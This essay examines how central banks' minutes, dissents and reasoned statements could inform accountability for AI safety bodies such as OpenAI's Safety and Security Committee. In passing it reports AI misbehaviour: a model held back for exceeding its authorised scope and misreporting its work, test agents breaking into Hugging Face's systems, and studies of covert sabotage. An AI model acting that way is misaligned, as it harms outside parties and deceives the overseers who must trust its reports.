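# Minutes, dissents and reasoned reports as accountability for independent AI safety bodies

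## Why a body protected from pressure has to explain itself

Legislatures sometimes give a decision to a small group of specialists and insulate the group, meaning that the people affected by its decisions cannot easily overrule the members, remove them or cut off their funding. Central banks, which set interest rates, are the best-known case. AI companies and governments have begun to create bodies with a similar role, which can delay or stop the release of an AI model. OpenAI, for example, has given such powers to a committee of its nonprofit's board. Voters cannot dismiss the members of an insulated body, and in most circumstances neither can the politicians or executives whom their decisions annoy. Outsiders therefore have to judge the body largely by the reasons, votes, minutes and answers to legislators that it publishes. Most research on this kind of publication concerns central banks.

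### Why insulate a decision at all

When a central bank lowers its interest rate, borrowing becomes cheaper, households and firms spend more, and employment tends to rise. Inflation tends to rise as well, but later. A government that cut rates six months before an election would get the extra jobs before the vote and the higher inflation after it.

One line of a standard economic model shows why the gain does not last. Eijffinger and Geraats (2006), in *How transparent are central banks?*, write inflation as

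π = πᵉ + b(y − ȳ) + s

where π is inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect, y the economy's output, ȳ the output it can sustain, b a positive constant and s a shock to supply. (They use the equation to sort kinds of disclosure, but it serves here too.) Leave out the shock, and output can exceed its sustainable level only when inflation exceeds what people expected. So a government that has promised low inflation can buy a short boom by breaking the promise. Once workers and shopkeepers see this coming, πᵉ goes up, output falls back to ȳ, and the country is left with higher inflation and no extra jobs. The promise is worth more when the person who would gain from breaking it has no power to do so.

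In *The evolution of the ECB's accountability practices during the crisis*, Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet (2018) make the same case in terms of delegation. They argue that independence protects monetary policy from governments tempted to alter it, and citizens from short-sighted motives that would divert the central bank from its task. They published in the European Central Bank's own bulletin, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

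In July 2026, for example, with midterm elections approaching, President Trump said that he wanted a rate cut but would defer to Kevin Warsh, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve (Halaschak, 2026, *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike before midterm*). Warsh had already promised to stay independent and bring inflation down, which probably ruled out cuts, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026).

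Rules protect some bodies from pressure. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Federal Reserve governor*. These rules are less secure than they look. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let one governor, Lisa Cook, keep her seat while she fights her dismissal. On the same day it held that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

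A company about to release an AI model faces a similar temptation. The launch brings revenue, publicity and investors' goodwill. If the model turns out to help criminals break into computer systems, the damage comes later and falls mostly on people outside the company. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) compares a company's leadership, under pressure from profit, to a president in direct control of the Federal Reserve, who might run the economy hot before every election. The company's temptation is worse in one respect, because expectations eventually cancel the politician's gain, whereas the company may keep its own.

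Formal power alone gives little protection. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but days later he was reinstated and the board was being replaced. Caputo concludes that safety staff inside AI companies need what independent agencies have, which is protection from removal and funding that does not depend on the company's growth. The Supreme Court's ruling makes such protection harder to secure for a national body in the United States. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a private, industry-funded regulator under government supervision, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Only the regulator's own board could remove board members, so a president could not.

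### Reasons, questions and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability in a way that suits insulated bodies well because it splits the concept into parts. An actor (a person or an organisation) has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

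Openness alone does not make a body accountable, since anyone can post documents on a website without a particular forum ever examining them. Bovens also requires an obligation, so voluntary publication is not enough. He agrees with those who consider possible sanctions essential, but he counts bad publicity and the loss of a career as "consequences".

Insulating officials from pressure reduces the consequences they face for their decisions, which critics regard as a fatal flaw. In the ruling on agency heads, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials remain accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove them. Fritze and Cole (2026) highlight this passage in *Takeaways from the Supreme Court's decisions expanding Trump's firing power*. On that view, officials who cannot be fired are unaccountable even if they explain their decisions well.

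The objection has force, but removal at will is not the only consequence that matters. Insulated officials can still lose their posts for misconduct, and a legislature can rewrite their mandate. Several countries, including the United Kingdom, have a formal procedure by which the government can overrule its central bank, and Eijffinger and Geraats note that such a procedure does not reduce transparency as long as it is explicit. The press and parliament can also damage officials' reputations. All these consequences depend on information. A minister who can dismiss officials at will can act on a hunch, but a parliamentary committee that can only criticise them needs grounds. A body subject to weak sanctions therefore owes fuller reasons and better answers than one whose members can be dismissed at will.

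The anti-corruption group Transparency International EU (2017) describes the European Central Bank's accountability as "answerability rather than democratic control", but in the same report it asks whether this arrangement still suits a bank that had stretched its mandate so far since 2008.

### Three committees

Three rate-setting committees supply most of the evidence, and they divide responsibility differently.

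The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets UK interest rates. In 1997 the government gave it operational independence and made it a mix of Bank officials and outside members. Each member has one vote and answers for it individually.

The 12 voting members of the US Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) are the seven Federal Reserve governors and a rotating group of regional reserve bank presidents (KIOS, *Trump taps Kevin Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve*, 2026).

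The Governing Council of the European Central Bank, made up of the bank's Executive Board and the governors of the national central banks, sets interest rates for the euro area. Under the EU treaties, the governors do not represent their own countries. Fraccaroli and colleagues stress that the Council answers collectively for its decisions, mainly to the European Parliament.

### Five things a body can be open about

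"Transparency" covers several separate practices. Geraats's *Central Bank Transparency* (2002) surveyed the theory of what disclosure does. Eijffinger and Geraats took from her work a division of transparency into five kinds, each matching a stage in making a decision. The division also fits a launch decision, meaning a decision to release an AI model, release it with limits, delay it or refuse it. The launch examples below are hypothetical.

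| Kind | What the body discloses | Interest rates | Launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Its objectives and their order of priority | The 2% inflation target that the UK finance minister sets for the MPC | The harms the body exists to prevent, and whether preventing them outranks revenue |
| Economic | The data, models and forecasts it relied on | The Bank of England's inflation forecasts | A summary of the safety tests that members had before them |
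| Procedural | How members reached the decision | Minutes and voting records | The number of votes for and against release |
| Policy | The decision, promptly, with an explanation and a hint of the next step | The Federal Reserve's statement after each meeting | A same-day notice of a delay, with the reason and the condition for lifting it |
| Operational | What happened afterwards | Published reviews of forecast errors | A later report on whether the model's safeguards held |

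Eijffinger and Geraats turned the five kinds into a score out of fifteen, with three questions for each, and applied it to nine central banks for 1998 to 2002. New Zealand, Sweden and the Bank of England scored highest, and Australia, Japan and Switzerland scored lowest. The ranking is long out of date, but the method is more useful because it shows that a body can be open about its goals and closed about its deliberations, which a single verdict of "transparent" would hide.

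Different kinds of openness may also have different effects. The two economists collect theoretical arguments that openness about goals, evidence and results could make a promise of low inflation more believable, that an account of the deliberations may improve decisions, and that a prompt explanation could make a rate change more effective. They call these open empirical questions and warn that disclosure can do harm. If a central bank announces a very uncertain forecast, people may disregard their own information and coordinate on the official number. A published safety score could plausibly have the same effect on outside testers, who might stop looking for problems where the official test found none.

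### Four aims on different time scales

Kevin Warsh's 2014 review for the Bank of England is the most detailed attempt to decide what one committee should publish, and when. In March 2014 the Bank confirmed to a parliamentary committee that it recorded meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) to check the minutes and then deleted the recordings. The Bank's governor, Mark Carney, asked Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor who would take over the Fed twelve years later, to review its practice. Warsh listened to recordings and interviewed every MPC member who had served since 2007.

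Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, judges openness by how well it serves four aims, rather than as a good in itself: sound decisions, effective communication, accountability and an accurate record for history. He considers broadcasting meetings live on television, which would release the most information soonest. He expects that members would then read from cautious scripts and settle the real business beforehand, which would harm all four aims.

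Warsh argues that the aims of disclosure matter at different times, so they conflict only if one disclosure has to serve them all at once. Communication matters in the hours after a decision, when markets and households need to know what the committee did and why. Accountability comes in the medium term, because nobody can tell straight away whether a rate decision was sound. The historical record can be published much later, provided someone keeps the papers. Sound decisions depend on the quality of the discussion before anything is published, and Warsh's concern is that publication should not spoil that discussion. His detailed recommendations on statements and minutes follow from this scheme.

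A safety body could follow the same schedule, with a short statement on the day of the decision, a fuller account once people have used the model for a while, and the complete file much later. It is unclear how long "a while" should be. Warsh could use the length of business cycles as a guide, but AI models have no equivalent.

### Where a launch decision differs from a rate decision

Warsh declined to extend his proposals to two other bodies at the Bank: the board of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises individual banks, and the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. His reasons matter here because an AI safety body resembles these two at least as much as it does the MPC.

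The MPC sets an interest rate that applies to everyone, and it mostly discusses figures for the whole economy. Bank supervisors work from confidential data about a single firm, and Warsh thought that publishing their internal discussions could undermine their judgements about that firm's safety. He wanted them to account for themselves through annual reports and regular appearances before Parliament. An AI body that refuses to let a company launch a product will likewise hold trade secrets, and its announcement may move the company's share price or help a rival.

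Some of the evidence is also dangerous to publish, because test results can contain hazardous detail, meaning information that would materially help someone cause harm or defeat a safeguard. Central banks rarely have this problem. Their secrets are mostly sensitive only for a time, so delay works well for them, and a frank remark about inflation can be published years later with little harm. But a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon may be as dangerous after five years as on the day of the meeting.

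There is no agreed target number, either. An outsider can compare UK inflation with the 2% target and see how far the MPC missed, but nobody has an equivalent figure for an acceptable AI launch. Thomas proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, but only to determine which developers his regulator would cover, and he concedes that it measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do. A body can work without a target. In the years that Eijffinger and Geraats studied, the Federal Reserve had several unranked objectives and no inflation target. A committee in that position has to state in words the standard it applied, or nobody can check whether it applied the same one last time.

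The hardest difference is that a correct refusal leaves nothing to observe. Inflation figures arrive every month whatever the MPC decides, but if a safety body blocks a model that would have caused a disaster, the world looks just as it would if the model had been harmless. Warsh saw the same problem in the Financial Policy Committee, whose members will most likely find their greatest fears "uncorroborated by events" if they do their jobs well. A bad release produces victims and headlines, while a needless refusal produces only a company's complaint about lost sales, which it would also make after a justified refusal. A rival's release of a comparable model, or a limited release to a few customers, can later supply some evidence. Often there will be none, and a critic will have little to go on except the reasons the members wrote down at the time.

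## What AI safety bodies publish about their decisions today

By late 2026 a handful of committees, trusts and government offices could influence whether a powerful AI model was released, or at least had a right to inspect it. They and the AI companies mostly publish information about the model itself, such as its safety test scores and the safeguards around it. Outsiders usually learn who approved a release, and whether anyone objected, only from a leak or a lawsuit.

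### Who has a say over a launch

OpenAI has the most formal arrangement. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. Executives brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay a release until they address its concerns.

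Those powers gained legal weight in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. In return, OpenAI agreed that directors deciding on safety and security would consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The committee kept its power to require safeguards and to halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that monitors the agreements, notes that OpenAI has published neither the contract language on the committee's right of approval nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

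The SSC is only partly insulated. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, though he may observe the company's board meetings. The SSC's other three members sat on both boards at the time of his interview in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but this is a weak check when nearly the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026 the Foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a second director with no seat on the company's board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors then sat on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics compiled a year after the agreements.

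The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, sits below the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging dangerous capabilities, the group assesses whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. In April 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group and that its leadership rotated yearly. The framework did not name the members.

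Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, consists of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trustees elect a growing share of Anthropic's directors, so they can change who runs the company, but they have no vote on individual models. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether the safeguards were adequate, and shared their reasoning with the board and the trustees. Google DeepMind relies on internal groups led by managers. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's principles, and its AGI Safety Council, under the co-founder Shane Legg, recommends protections against extreme risks.

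Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test those models, and restrict or recall them. A scientific panel of independent experts, established by Implementing Regulation 2025/454, can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Act requires the panel to give the facts and its reasons in the alert, but the alert goes to the Office rather than to the public. The Act also requires each expert to make a public declaration of interests, so outsiders can check for bias even when they cannot read the advice.

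American arrangements are newer and looser. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI cited the accord in November when it gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Another, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. The assessors can find and report problems, under protocols for disputes and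 publication listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but OpenAI decides whether to launch.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Power over a launch | What outsiders can read about its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The nonprofit's board | Can require safeguards, delay or halt | Its general powers; no regular record of decisions, reasons or votes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company | Assesses risks and safeguards | Findings that the company publishes as its own |
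| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Indirect, through electing directors | Its appointments to the board |
| Google DeepMind's two councils | The company | Internal review and advice | Descriptions of their roles |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Can investigate; the Commission can restrict or recall | Guidance and formal acts of the Commission |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Can alert the AI Office | Members' declarations of interests |
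| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI, by agreement | None | Their own reports, on agreed terms |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped to select the rest | None over AI models; can overrule Meta on individual posts | Full written decisions, including minority views |

None of the company bodies that deal with launches routinely publishes minutes or votes. The body in the table that publishes most fully, Meta's Oversight Board, has no say over AI models.

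### Evidence without a decision

Companies publish a good deal of evidence, usually in system cards, which developers release alongside a model to describe its capabilities, the risks that testers found and the measures taken against them. When OpenAI reformed the SSC in 2024, it promised to look for more ways to explain its safety work and cited its system cards, which covered outside testing and built-in safeguards, as the example. It did not promise to publish the committee's decisions.

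OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, shows how informative such a document can be. It announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier thought this possible, and explained that further testing had settled the matter. The document gives a finding, a standard and a summary of evidence, which is more than many regulators offer. But it states the finding collectively ("We now believe"), and that wording doesn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group was unanimous or split.

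In Eijffinger and Geraats's terms for central banks, this is economic openness without procedural openness. The gap matters because test results seldom determine the decision. Someone has to judge whether a model that resists most attempts at misuse resists enough of them, and competent people can disagree about the same results.

Whether a model needs a system card is such a judgement. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. The newsletter Obsolete noted that Deep Research, an earlier product, had reached users weeks before its safety report. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to find out what OpenAI had promised on safety and who was working on it.

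OpenAI's rules assigning responsibility for safety decisions are public but partly out of date. Not For Private Gain observed in September 2026 that OpenAI had last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention the SSC's power to require safeguards. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, which can penalize violations of the framework, and the EU's code of practice. According to the coalition, the newer framework leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If so, the clearest public account of who decides what is in the Preparedness Framework, which has less legal force.

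Anthropic has come closer to publishing a disagreement. In October 2025 it released a pilot report on sabotage risk, which examined whether Claude Opus 4 might undermine the company from within, along with reviews by its own stress-testing team and by METR. Both sets of reviewers broadly accepted that the risk was very low, and both explained which parts of the argument they found unconvincing. However, the reviews concerned a risk assessment for a model already in use, so they do not show what anyone argued before its release.

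### Two delays that came out in court

O'Brien asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. He confirmed only that the committee could request a delay until the company had put certain protections in place.

Kolter testified in 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit origins. He said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He also said that its requests for information, or for more data before a final review, had led to many other delays, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but wrote that the public still lacked details of when and why the committee had acted.

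OpenAI does not appear to have announced either delay as a decision of the SSC, though it has announced postponements on safety grounds. In July 2025, for example, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was holding back a model with openly downloadable weights to run more safety tests. His announcement did not mention the committee, and the public record does not show whether this was one of Kolter's two delays or management's own choice.

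The missing details limit the testimony's value as evidence of oversight. Two formal requests might reflect a vigilant committee and a cooperative company, or a committee that raised only objections the company was happy to accept. A date and a sentence of explanation would help distinguish these possibilities. An outsider could then check the model's system card to see whether the protection the committee requested was in place at launch.

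Kolter's remark about informal delays raises a problem for disclosure rules that cover only formal decisions. A committee that asks for another round of tests changes the launch without making a formal decision. Under such a rule, the SSC's record would show two interventions and omit the "many other times", which may have made more difference. The company would also have a reason to prefer that the committee keep its objections informal.

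At the same trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is one witness's account of a conversation, given in a case between rivals, and a record of the lawyers' advice made at the time would be better evidence.

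Courts are a forum in Bovens's sense because they can compel answers that a committee would rather not give. But they hear a case only when somebody sues, and the lawyers ask what helps their clients. Kolter faced questions about the SSC because Musk wanted to prove something about OpenAI's structure. If Musk had not sued, the public would probably still not know that the committee had ever used its main power.

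### The model that "didn't quite meet the bar"

On 28 September 2026, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* has the fullest version of the statement. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models but did not respect limits as well as OpenAI wanted.

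This public explanation is unusually frank. It gives a specific fault and a reason the fault is hard to fix, and it came on the day the news broke. It still falls some way short of a statement of reasons, meaning a short text issued with a decision that sets out what the body decided, by what standard and on what evidence. Jain called the standard an "extremely high bar" but did not define it. Press reports of the statement contain no test results and no condition the model would have to meet before release.

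Even the decision is unclear. CBS News reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model to the public, while Associated Press (2026) described a delay prompted by its researchers' concerns. The difference matters to customers, competitors and anyone who later checks whether OpenAI kept to its decision. If the company releases a model under the same name six months later, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it reversed its decision or carried it out.

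Neither report mentions the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group or a vote. The researchers' concerns may have persuaded management directly, or the SSC may have stepped in, as Kolter testified it had done before. In the first case, the company restrained itself when it had already paused training of its most advanced models and faced heavy public pressure. In the second, a body with a duty only to the mission overrode people who wanted to launch. Anyone judging whether OpenAI would show similar restraint under less public pressure and more competition would want to know which happened.

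### The first mission report

The annual report on progress towards the mission, which the restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to publish, could fill some of these gaps. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later, but by mid-November 2026 there was no clear sign that it had appeared. That month, company spokesman Drew Pusateri defended OpenAI's openness in a reply quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cited technical and independent reports on its security incidents but did not mention a mission report.

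It is therefore too early to judge what OpenAI will tell the public about the SSC, but the terms of the duty are already a concern. The company writes the report, although the SSC is supposed to oversee the company. The Bank of England's rate-setters, by comparison, publish an account of their own meetings. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that the board of a public benefit corporation decides how to weigh the interests it serves. A report that praised the company's commitment to safety and described the committee's role in a paragraph might well satisfy the wording of the agreements.

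Not For Private Gain listed what it wanted the report to cover. Several items concern the SSC:

- when and how the committee required safeguards, or delayed or halted a release
- what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and so falls under its right of approval
- how much money and staff the company has given it, in figures that readers can compare from year to year
- when the company told it about security incidents, and what it did in response

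According to Not For Private Gain's *November update* on the agreements, the attorneys general defined "safety and security issues" to include all actions and decisions of the SSC's members. Directors may therefore consider only the mission when they act on the committee, but the definition does not specify which of the company's decisions must come before it.

The last item refers to an incident in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but had advised that there was no need to stop it. It also disclosed that testing resumed on 7 July, three days after the agents had crashed an internal server. Advising against a stop and resuming the test were both safety decisions, although no launch was involved. Not For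 Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. If so, the committee learns about a model mainly from the people whose work it is reviewing, and a published record of its decisions would depend on the same information.

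### Why the companies say little

Kolter gave confidentiality as the reason, but that alone does little to explain why the committee's outcomes should be confidential as well as its discussions. The MPC keeps its members' discussions largely private but still announces its decisions.

Trade secrets are a better reason for not publishing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well the company's successive models predict text, which AI companies normally guard closely. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. If the SSC published a notice that it had delayed an unannounced model, rivals would likewise learn that the model exists and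 is in trouble. That secret loses most of its value once the model is on sale, so trade secrecy supports delaying publication more than it supports never publishing.

Security is the most serious reason for withholding information, where it applies, because a full account of a refusal may contain hazardous detail. The items on the coalition's list that concern the committee itself, such as its budget and the number of times it intervened, contain no such detail. Companies can reasonably withhold parts of a record for security reasons, but not the fact that a decision took place.

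Legal exposure may discourage publication more than other concerns do, though it gets less public attention. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the company's public assurances about secure testing misled customers, because OpenAI knew that its safeguards were inadequate. If a safety committee had published a dissent warning about those safeguards, the state's lawyers would surely have quoted it. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that any candid statement about risk might be used against the company in court.

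Withholding information also carries legal risk. The same complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. It also claims that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. Pusateri replied that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would continue to work with the attorney general. The company has published detailed reports on the attack.

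Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI has been open about how its models behaved and much less open about how its overseers did. A company that volunteers information about its overseers takes on a legal risk that its quieter rivals avoid, which is an argument for requiring all of them to disclose it. Outsiders have to take oversight largely on trust. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that OpenAI's commitments might be "a really big deal" or might be words on paper, and that nobody yet knew which. A year later, the main evidence for the more hopeful view is the two delays Kolter described in his testimony.

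### A company-funded body that publishes disagreement

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can pay for a body that criticises it in writing. Meta created the board to review its decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through a trust so that executives cannot simply withhold next year's budget. The board has issued more than 200 written decisions, each setting out the facts, the rules applied and the board's reasoning. Where members disagreed, the decision explains what "a minority" believed and why, but it names no one, so readers cannot hold a particular member to a dissent.

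The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely in January 2021. That May, the board upheld the suspension but found that the company's rules provided no basis for an indefinite penalty, and told Facebook to choose a defined one. A minority also wanted to set minimum conditions for his return. The board disclosed that Facebook had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions. The following month, Facebook set the suspension at two years.

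An AI safety committee could copy the simple practice of publishing the number of unanswered questions. The number reveals nothing about the subject, but it puts pressure on the company and shows readers that the decision rests on incomplete information.

The board's powers are narrow. Meta has to carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's wider recommendations are only advice, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days. Meta has adopted many of them. But publishing good reasons for its decisions did not give the board a say in a major decision in January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not said whether it had examined their effect on human rights.

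Two differences complicate the comparison with launches. The board mostly judges posts that people have already seen, so it can describe the evidence freely. It also has about twenty members, so a reader who learns that "a minority" objected cannot easily guess who they were. The SSC had four members when O'Brien wrote about it. If it reported that one of them had opposed a launch, readers would have only four people to guess from, and colleagues inside the company would probably know immediately who it was.

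## Statements and minutes: what is written down and when it is published

Meta's Oversight Board explains each case in one written decision. Central banks usually use two documents. A statement issued with the decision gives the main reasons in a few paragraphs, and the minutes give an edited summary of the discussion, agreed by the members. Banks differ in how much they put in each document and how long they take to publish the minutes. Kevin Warsh has tried to change these practices twice, at the Bank of England in 2014 and at the Federal Reserve since May 2026, in nearly opposite directions.

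### One decision, from briefing to publication

In August 2014 the MPC left the UK interest rate at 0.5%, where it had stood for more than five years. Warsh, who was reviewing the Bank's practice that summer, described the committee's usual monthly timetable. The account below applies that timetable to the August meeting.

On the Friday before the meeting, Bank staff briefed the members on the latest data, and from then on the members avoided public comment on policy. August was one of the four months in which the Bank published a forecast, so the members had already spent part of the previous three weeks in meetings about the forecast.

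The committee's nine members met at 3pm on Wednesday 6 August in a small room with about half a dozen other people. One member introduced each topic, such as financial markets or costs and prices. The others questioned the interpretation and suggested alternatives, many of which they dropped. On Thursday morning the members gave their conclusions. Most brought a written text and spoke for five to ten minutes before voting. The deputy governor for monetary policy always spoke first and the Governor last, which presumably made it harder for the others to simply follow the Governor's view.

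At midday the Bank issued a press release with the outcome and no reasons or votes.

Drafting the minutes took much longer than making the decision. A small secretariat of senior staff, three of whom had sat in the meeting, condensed several hours of discussion into about a dozen pages. Members received a draft by the following Tuesday, sent in comments and received a second draft. They met on the Monday after that to agree the text line by line. They often challenged passages that they thought misrepresented them. The Bank published the minutes at 9.30am on Wednesday 20 August. The minutes gave the committee's conclusions on each topic, reported differing views without naming who held them ("For some members…") and ended with each member's vote by name.

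The August minutes showed that two members, Martin Weale and Ian McCafferty, had voted to raise the rate, the first split vote on the rate in three years. Thirteen days earlier, the Bank had announced only that the rate was unchanged, and it had since presented its new forecast to the press without disclosing the vote. Warsh found that the delay forced members to obscure their views in public. Once the minutes were out, they crowded their speeches into the ten days or so before the next quiet period.

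### The reform of 2014

Warsh's review began with the erased recordings, but he found a clearer fault in what the Bank published on decision day. When the MPC left policy unchanged, it explained its decision the same day less than 5% of the time. All the other banks in his comparison gave their reasons at once, in a statement or a regular press conference. The Bank gave its reasons later in the minutes, though it published those faster than any of the others.

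He proposed a statement of about half a dozen paragraphs, published with the decision. It would cover the economy at home and abroad, the outlook for growth and inflation, the balance of risks, and the committee's "reaction function", meaning how it would respond to new developments. It would list the votes by name and summarise the dissenters' arguments without saying who made them.

Warsh wanted the minutes to cover the first day in more detail. They already recorded the committee's conclusions about, for example, a run of surprising inflation figures. He asked that they also include the rival explanations members had considered and the weight they gave to each. If members had debated whether to raise rates early and gradually or later and perhaps faster, the minutes should explain the trade-off. He also meant the fuller minutes to make up for another of his recommendations, that the Bank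 stop recording the first day altogether to protect candour.

He also thought the committee met too often. The economic picture rarely changes in four weeks, and staff spent each month preparing for one meeting, documenting it and starting on the next. He recommended eight meetings a year instead of twelve.

At the press conference recorded in the Bank of England's *Publication of the Warsh Review and the Bank's Response* (2014), the Governor, Mark Carney, accepted the package and went further on timing. He said the Bank would publish the minutes themselves, not only a summary, at the same time as the decision. After eight years, it would release transcripts of the second day of each meeting, along with the staff papers that had influenced the vote. Staff would stamp and archive those papers at the time of the decision, so that nobody could later select only the evidence that made the committee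 look good.

Chris Giles of the Financial Times asked about something the review had left out. He said accountability also means that the public can ask questions, and the Bank's monetary policy work had a blanket exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Carney answered by listing what the Bank would volunteer. He did not offer to give up the exemption, so the Bank kept control of what it disclosed about its rate decisions.

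The Bank began publishing its decision and minutes together in August 2015, and Parliament later changed the law that had required a meeting every month. The committee now votes the day before the announcement, so staff have a few hours to finish a text that once took two weeks, and they must write much of it while members are still arguing. The main drawback of the reform is probably that members have less time to notice when a draft oversimplifies what they said.

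### Four central banks compared

| | On the day | Fuller account | Delay | Does it name speakers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Summary, votes by name, full minutes | The same minutes | None | Yes, since November 2025 |
| Federal Reserve | Short statement with the vote; press conference | Minutes | Three weeks | No |
| European Central Bank | Statement by the president; press conference | An "account" of the meeting | About four weeks | No, and it gives no vote count |
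| Riksbank (Sweden) | Decision with reasons; press conference | Minutes | About a week | Yes |

In November 2025, the Bank of England replaced its descriptions of unnamed groups of members with a short paragraph from each member, under their name. The Riksbank has attributed arguments to members by name in its minutes since 2007.

Some of the variation follows from who has to answer for the decision. Ellen Meade, a former adviser to the Federal Reserve's board, told Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that MPC members answer to Parliament individually, whereas Alan Greenspan, as Fed chairman, told Congress that the FOMC answers as a committee. The European Central Bank has a further reason to leave names out, because its governors must not represent their own countries and would face pressure at home over their recorded remarks.

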